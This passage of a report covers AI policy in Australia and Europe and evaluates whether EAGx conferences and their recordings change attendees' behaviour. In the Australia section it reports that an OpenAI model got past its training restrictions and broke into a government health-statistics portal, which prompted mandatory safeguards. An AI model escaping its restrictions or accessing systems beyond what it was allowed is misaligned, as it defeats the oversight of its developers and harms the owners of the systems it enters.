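By late 2026, Australian policy had come to look much like this division. According to the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, released in July 2026, the government now has an AI Safety Institute that has begun testing advanced systems and is doing alignment research with CSIRO, the national science agency. The release also set out work on privacy, workplace safety and consumer law. Leigh's part was to examine consumer-law options on matters such as shops that use surveillance to set individual prices.

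The government's other July announcement, *AI in Australia's interests*, was mainly about infrastructure. In it, ministers promised legal standards that would require large data centres to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. They expected to legislate early in 2027. These plans give Australia some of the influence that Saeri's group had looked for, because the country has land and renewable energy that AI companies want, and it can set conditions for their use.

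A security breach then pushed the government towards rules for the models themselves. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got past its restrictions during training and broke into a government portal for health statistics. OpenAI told the government only in September, through a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the effect on the systems was minor but called the unauthorised access and the delay unacceptable.

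On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and mandatory standards for companies with frontier models, the most capable ones. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. One was to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. The regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

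Albanese called Australia a "first mover", but the EU already had comparable powers in force.

| | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | in force since August 2026 | announced, needs legislation |
| Outside testing | AI Office can evaluate models and demand access | developers must allow independent evaluation |
| Safety plans | signatories of the code write a framework and report on each model | developers must publish safety frameworks |
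| Incidents | the code includes incident reporting | developers must notify the government rapidly |
| Penalties | up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | "significant", with criminal penalties under consideration |

Under the Australian plan, a country without leading AI companies can still regulate them by making its rules a condition of doing business there. This works only if the market is valuable enough to justify complying, and Australia's is much smaller than the EU's. But if Australia's requirements are close to European ones, a company that already complies in Europe would have little extra to do and little reason to leave.

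Advocates had asked for an institute and mandatory rules well before the breach, but White describes the November plan as a response to the incident, so the earlier requests don't show that advocates brought it about. Their work may have helped officials draft the plan quickly, but the announcements don't show whether it did.

### The Nordic countries: distance and competition

Esben Kran gave a talk at EAGxNordics 2023 called "AI Safety Research Outside the Hubs: A Guide for Aspiring Researchers". Bergman's listing doesn't describe Kran's advice, but researchers outside the main centres may have fewer colleagues to learn from and fewer employers nearby, regardless of local law.

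A year later, a general careers talk at the conference also addressed distance. Maria Bækkelie, a former curator of the 80,000 Hours job board, encouraged people to look beyond the board's usual British, American and remote positions. She discussed how to find useful work locally, and how some people avoid good jobs because the board hasn't endorsed them.

Kristian Rönn spoke at the same 2024 conference on "Darwinian Traps and Opportunities for Global Governance". He had left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to found Normative, a carbon accounting company. According to the description, he argued that people are drawn to short-term success at the expense of their survival and deepest values, and applied this argument to problems ranging from unpleasant workplaces to nuclear war, climate change and AI.

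Two competing AI companies could fall into such a trap. Both might prefer that everyone test models for six months before release. But if one releases early, it gains customers and investment, and the more careful company falls behind. Eventually only the companies that cut testing survive, even if nobody wanted that.

Rönn's remedy was cooperation, supported by accounting methods that would track what people really value. This is easier to do for climate change than for AI, because companies can count emissions in tonnes, but the chance that a model escapes human control has no agreed unit or record of past cases. The EU code's rough risk estimates are one attempt at this kind of accounting for AI. Companies have a reason to underestimate their own risk, so such accounts also need outside auditors. A country that acts alone can audit only the companies within its reach.

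Neither Kran's title nor Rönn's description mentions Nordic law. Denmark, Finland and Sweden belong to the EU, so the AI Act applies there. The EAGxVirtual lectures could therefore have been useful to a Nordic listener who wanted to work on regulation.

### Africa, Latin America, Asia and Canada

Bergman's incomplete list has no EAGx talks from Latin America, India, Southeast Asia, Africa or Canada, so it can't show what speakers there said about AI policy. It does include six talks from the 2024 EA Nigeria Summit, which was not an EAGx. Their topics include farm animals, charity programmes and the use of data to hold governments to account, and none of their descriptions mentions AI.

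At EA Global London 2024, also outside the EAGx series, Cambridge doctoral student Cecil Abungu and Colombian lawyer Roberto Tinoco discussed the role of the global South in reducing AI risks. According to the talk's description, they considered why these countries must help shape international rules if the world is to manage the risks effectively. Saeri's group had asked whether Australia could lead other countries, while Abungu and Tinoco were concerned with whether poorer countries would be included at all.

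Who gets a say also affects what the rules contain. If only a few rich countries write safety standards, they may overlook misuse in languages their testers don't speak, or require checks that a small regulator can't afford. But wider participation can slow agreement, which is a problem if AI advances as quickly as recent forecasts suggest.

### Do the differences reflect regional priorities?

The evidence for a specifically Australian concern is fairly good. Organisers devoted a keynote panel and a careers talk to Australian policy, and the local discussion notes and the work of Good Ancestors show that people there were asking what their country could do about AI. The conference recordings alone would be misleading. None of the nine talks Bergman lists from EAGxAustralia 2023 mentions AI in its title or description, but the list omits Kidd and Fodor's session at that conference on whether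 AI is an existential risk.

The European emphasis on law is harder to attribute to regional priorities. The lectures on the EU code were given at an online conference open to people from any country, so they don't show what organisers in Berlin or Oxford thought their attendees needed. They were also given later than the other policy sessions in Europe, while experts were drafting the code. A conference in Berlin that month might also have covered the code, which a virtual conference could not have done in 2022.

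In the Nordic countries, two talks in successive years about working away from the usual centres suggest a lasting local interest, though two is a small sample. Rönn's subject was global and would have suited any of the conferences. A fairer comparison would use the full programmes of several conferences from the same year, including unfilmed sessions.

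## Do the conferences and their recordings change what people do?

The most careful public attempt to answer this question found no change after six months. *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes* (Fodor and Tidmarsh, 2024) reports a survey of EAGxAustralia 2023 attendees before and after the event. The result is more credible because Fodor and Tidmarsh helped organise the conference and had little to gain from reporting that it had no detectable effect. But the survey was small, and it did not test recordings.

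### What the survey measured

In its usual surveys, CEA asks attendees how many connections they made and what they plan to do next. People who enjoyed a conference may answer generously, and many plans are never carried out. Fodor and Tidmarsh asked about current attitudes and recent behaviour instead. Of roughly 300 accepted applicants, 65 answered in the weeks before the conference, and 38 of them answered again about six months later. The comparison group of people who didn't attend, recruited largely through a mailing list, shrank from 69 to 40.

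Twenty of the 21 questions had numerical answers:

- Four covered events attended, donations, the importance of EA principles in the person's life, and the number of people in the movement they knew well enough to ask a favour.
- Eight asked how much priority the movement should give to particular causes, including AI risk.
- Eight asked how recently the person had done things such as volunteer or apply for a job at an EA organisation, on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (within the past day).

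The analysis used a method called difference in differences, which compares how much each group changed. Attendees' average donations over six months rose by A$43, while the comparison group's fell by A$1,263, so the estimated effect of the conference is the difference, A$1,306. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a bad year for the movement.

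Donations were the only measure with a statistically significant gap between the groups, and Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't believe the gap was real. Many Australians donate just before the tax year ends in June, so those gifts showed up in the first survey but not the second. When likely annual donors were excluded, the gap shrank to A$341 and was no longer significant. The other 19 measures, including the priority given to AI risk, showed no significant difference in how the groups changed. Fodor and Tidmarsh say they can rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures.

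### Was the comparison fair?

The groups were quite different before the conference began.

| Before the conference | Attendees | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Events attended in six months | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| People they could ask a favour | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| Donations in six months | A$839 | A$2,430 |
| Volunteering (0–5) | 2.46 | 1.43 |
| Applying for EA jobs (0–5) | 2.41 | 0.55 |

Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect that the comparison group had more professionals and fewer students, but they didn't ask about age. One reader argued that the groups were too different for the difference-in-differences method. The reply was that the method doesn't need equal starting points, only groups that would have changed by similar amounts without the conference. A large benefit could have been hidden only if attendees were heading for a steep decline that the conference cancelled out.

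People may be most likely to attend in the year when they are most enthusiastic, and enthusiasm tends to fall after its peak. Another critic added that the movement wasn't growing overall, so its most active members would, on average, become less involved as others took their place. A conference that slowed this decline could still look useless in the survey.

Past conferences also complicate the comparison. If attending in 2022 had a lasting effect, a returning attendee's answers before the 2023 conference would already reflect it. The survey didn't ask about previous attendance, and two readers thought their first EAGx had mattered far more than later conferences.

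Another concern was that some attendees couldn't score much higher. Some may already work for an EA organisation, donate 10% of their income and attend every local event, while a single parent or shift worker may have no time to do more. The survey's defenders replied that if these people can't become more involved, the conference really doesn't raise average involvement. The averages of about 2.4 out of 5 for volunteering and job applications also suggest that many attendees had room to score higher.

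But involvement is a poor measure of how much good someone does. One commenter had donated half of their income, helped to run a local group and written publicly about EA, then moved into biosecurity after discussions with others in the movement. They thought the new work was far more valuable, though it had required hardly any more involvement. The job question has a similar flaw, because someone who finds a job through the conference has less reason to keep applying and could score lower as a result.

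### How much does a null result show?

Willem Sleegers, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, made a tool to calculate the survey's statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. With 40 respondents in one group and 38 in the other, the survey would detect a difference of 0.2 points only 22.8% of the time. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take about 200 people in each group. A difference of 0.2 points could matter, because it could mean that one attendee in five moved up one level, for example from last volunteering a few weeks ago to volunteering within the past week.

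Detecting a difference half as large takes four times the sample, so on the same assumptions the survey had 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.45 points. This made it a reasonable test for large changes in average behaviour but not for modest ones.

Suppose someone thinks that no effect and a 0.2-point effect are equally likely. A single test would find nothing significant 95% of the time if there was no effect, and 77% of the time if there was a 0.2-point effect. After a null result, they should put the chance of no effect at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.77), or about 55%, which is only slightly above the 50% they started with. If the alternative was a 0.45-point effect, the same calculation gives 83%.

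Several null results are stronger evidence than one. If the conference had raised all eight activity scores by 0.2 and the tests were independent, there would be about a 13% chance of missing every effect. The tests aren't independent, since someone who becomes keener may read, volunteer and apply for jobs more. The true chance is therefore probably between 13% and the 77% chance that a single test would miss its effect. The survey is some evidence against a modest effect on all eight activities, but it can't rule one out.

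Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested a randomised trial in which about 60 applicants on the borderline of acceptance are split into two groups and only one group attends. This would avoid comparing unlike groups. But 30 people in each group is even fewer than the survey had, so the trial would need to combine many conferences. It would also provide little evidence about the strongest applicants, because organisers would never decide their admission at random.

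### CEA's answer: a few large changes

Ollie Base of CEA's events team welcomed the survey but didn't expect it to change CEA's view of how the conferences work. CEA mainly wants attendees to find new roles, opportunities and collaborators, and it thinks much of the value comes from a few people. Base conceded that donations and connections are also goals, and so found the lack of a lasting effect on them interesting.

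A survey of 38 attendees is badly suited to finding rare successes. If one in ten attendees made a major career change, the survey would include about four of them. Fodor and Tidmarsh asked attendees to describe their plans for improving the world, which was the question best suited to finding such changes, but they found no consistent pattern in the answers and didn't analyse them further.

Base had looked for such changes in early 2023 by surveying about 500 people who had attended EAGx conferences or CEA-funded retreats three to eight months earlier. Base scored their written accounts, giving 50 points for starting a project in an EA cause area, 20 for a job, internship or full-time grant, 10 for switching to an EA cause area, 5 for meeting a future collaborator and 1 for meeting someone who inspired them to take an opportunity or cause more seriously. Base then reduced the scores for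 outcomes that attendees thought might have happened anyway.

The in-person EAGx conferences averaged about 1.1 points per attendee, so one new job counted as much as 18 average attendees. The three best stories from each event accounted for 20–55% of its points. Some of these stories concerned AI safety. One attendee said that without EAGxSingapore they would never have received funding for independent alignment research, or had the courage to apply to a training programme that later accepted them.

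These stories support CEA's account, but they don't rule out that ambitious people would have found similar work without a conference. There was no comparison group, and attendees had to guess what would otherwise have happened to them. Base acknowledged that the pattern in the scores came partly from the scoring method, since a scale from 1 to 50 tends to concentrate the points in a few people. The evaluation's main purpose was to compare EAGx conferences with retreats. It found retreats less cost-effective, but comparing two kinds of event can't show that either is better than no event.

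EAGx conferences cost about $1,219 per point, or roughly $24,000 for an outcome worth as much as a new job. That would be cheap if the job went to a good alignment researcher who would otherwise have left the field, but expensive if the conference only led someone to apply sooner.

In the movement's 2024 survey of its members, about 23% of respondents said EA Global or EAGx was among the largest positive influences on their ability to have an impact in the past year, compared with 42% for personal contact with others in the movement. These figures are also self-reported, and the first combines two conference series, but they fit the idea that the meetings matter more than the lectures.

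Donation pledges are easier to verify than whether attendees felt inspired. Herbert (2026), in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025*, reported 57 pledges from 517 attendees, 26 to give 10% of income and 31 trial pledges. Herbert and mariekedev (2026), in *EA Netherlands*, put the expected lifetime donations at about $2.9 million, or $436,000 after adjusting for what people would have given anyway. Even the lower figure exceeds the conference's cost of about €200,000. However, that estimate depends on people keeping their pledges for decades, and the number of pledges was a record for an EAGx, so other conferences probably did worse.

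Better evidence may come from CEA. In the discussion of *CEA is growing again*, a new staff member responsible for evaluation said that measuring career changes and donations was a top priority, but had no results to share yet.

### Does anyone watch the recordings?

Recordings could reach many more people than a conference, but only if people watch them. Sasha Berezhnoi, an organiser of EAGxVirtual, commented under *EAGxVirtual 2024* (AllisonA, Berezhnoi and colleagues, 2024) that most people, Berezhnoi included, watch talks only if they attend them live. This was one reason to value the public livestream. The comment is an organiser's impression rather than a measurement, but CEA's experience is consistent with it. Nathan (2023), in *How much do EAGs cost and why*, explained that CEA was recording fewer EA Global sessions largely because uploaded talks had historically received few views.

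Some readers disagreed. One watched conference talks over dinner to keep up with causes outside their own field, and suggested that CEA had simply not advertised the videos enough. The same reader pointed out that attendees who know a talk will be online can skip it and meet someone instead, a benefit that view counts don't measure. CEA had considered this benefit but still decided to cut back.

YouTube shows each talk's view count, but nobody appears to have compiled them for EAGx sessions on AI. Newcomers who search for AI safety have many alternatives to these talks. *How to improve EA's presence on YouTube* counts at least nineteen AI safety channels with over ten thousand subscribers. By contrast, a search for "wild animal suffering" mostly turns up lectures from EA conferences. A recorded talk may therefore matter more on an obscure subject than on AI.

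The number of viewers needed to justify a recording depends on how much time and money it takes to make. The commenter who wanted volunteers to film talks on their phones estimated that five viewers would be enough, guessing that each session would take about 90 minutes of work and that someone who watched for at least 20 minutes would get about 20% of the value of those 90 minutes.

CEA may still have been right to film less, because professional filming is far more expensive. Nathan put the cost at about $50,000 per stage at EA Global, or about $3,300 per talk if a stage hosts 15 talks. On the commenter's assumptions, with time worth $30 an hour, each viewer is worth $9, so a professionally filmed talk needs about 370 viewers to cover its cost. EAGxNYC had already recorded its talks on phones by then, so the cheap option was at least practical.

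### What would a test of the recordings have to measure?

View counts are only a first step in measuring a recording's effect. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, a 2025 attempt to compare video makers, estimates how many minutes people watched per dollar spent, then adjusts for the audience's influence, how well the video conveys its message and how much the evaluator agrees with that message. Even the watch time is disputed. The estimate assumed that viewers watch about a third of a video when its maker supplied no figure, but one video maker replied that the average for his most viewed podcasts was 12%. For a 50-minute EAGx talk, a third is about 17 minutes and 12% is 6 minutes.

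Minutes watched also don't show whether anyone acted. Three people said they work in AI safety because of videos by Robert Miles, a well-known YouTuber on the subject. Their accounts make it plausible that a video can influence a career, but they don't show how often this happens or whether these three would have entered the field anyway.

To test properly whether a talk changes what people do, researchers would recruit people who had agreed to watch one, then randomly assign half to an AI safety talk and half to a talk on something else. They would record how much people watched and what they understood. Months later, they would check whether people had taken a step such as applying to a training programme, preferably from the programme's records rather than people's memories.

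Such a test would have to be large. If the talk raised the share who applied from 2% to 3%, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Emailing a link to half of CEA's roughly 64,000 newsletter subscribers would work only if enough of them watched the talk. If one in ten did, the difference between the groups would shrink to a tenth of a percentage point, and each group would need more than 300,000 people.

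The test would be feasible with a more common outcome, such as starting an introductory AI safety course. If the talk raised the share who did so from 10% to 15%, about 700 people in each group would be enough to detect the increase. EAGxVirtual 2024 had over 1,000 attendees, so two online conferences of that size could provide enough participants if most attendees agreed to take part.
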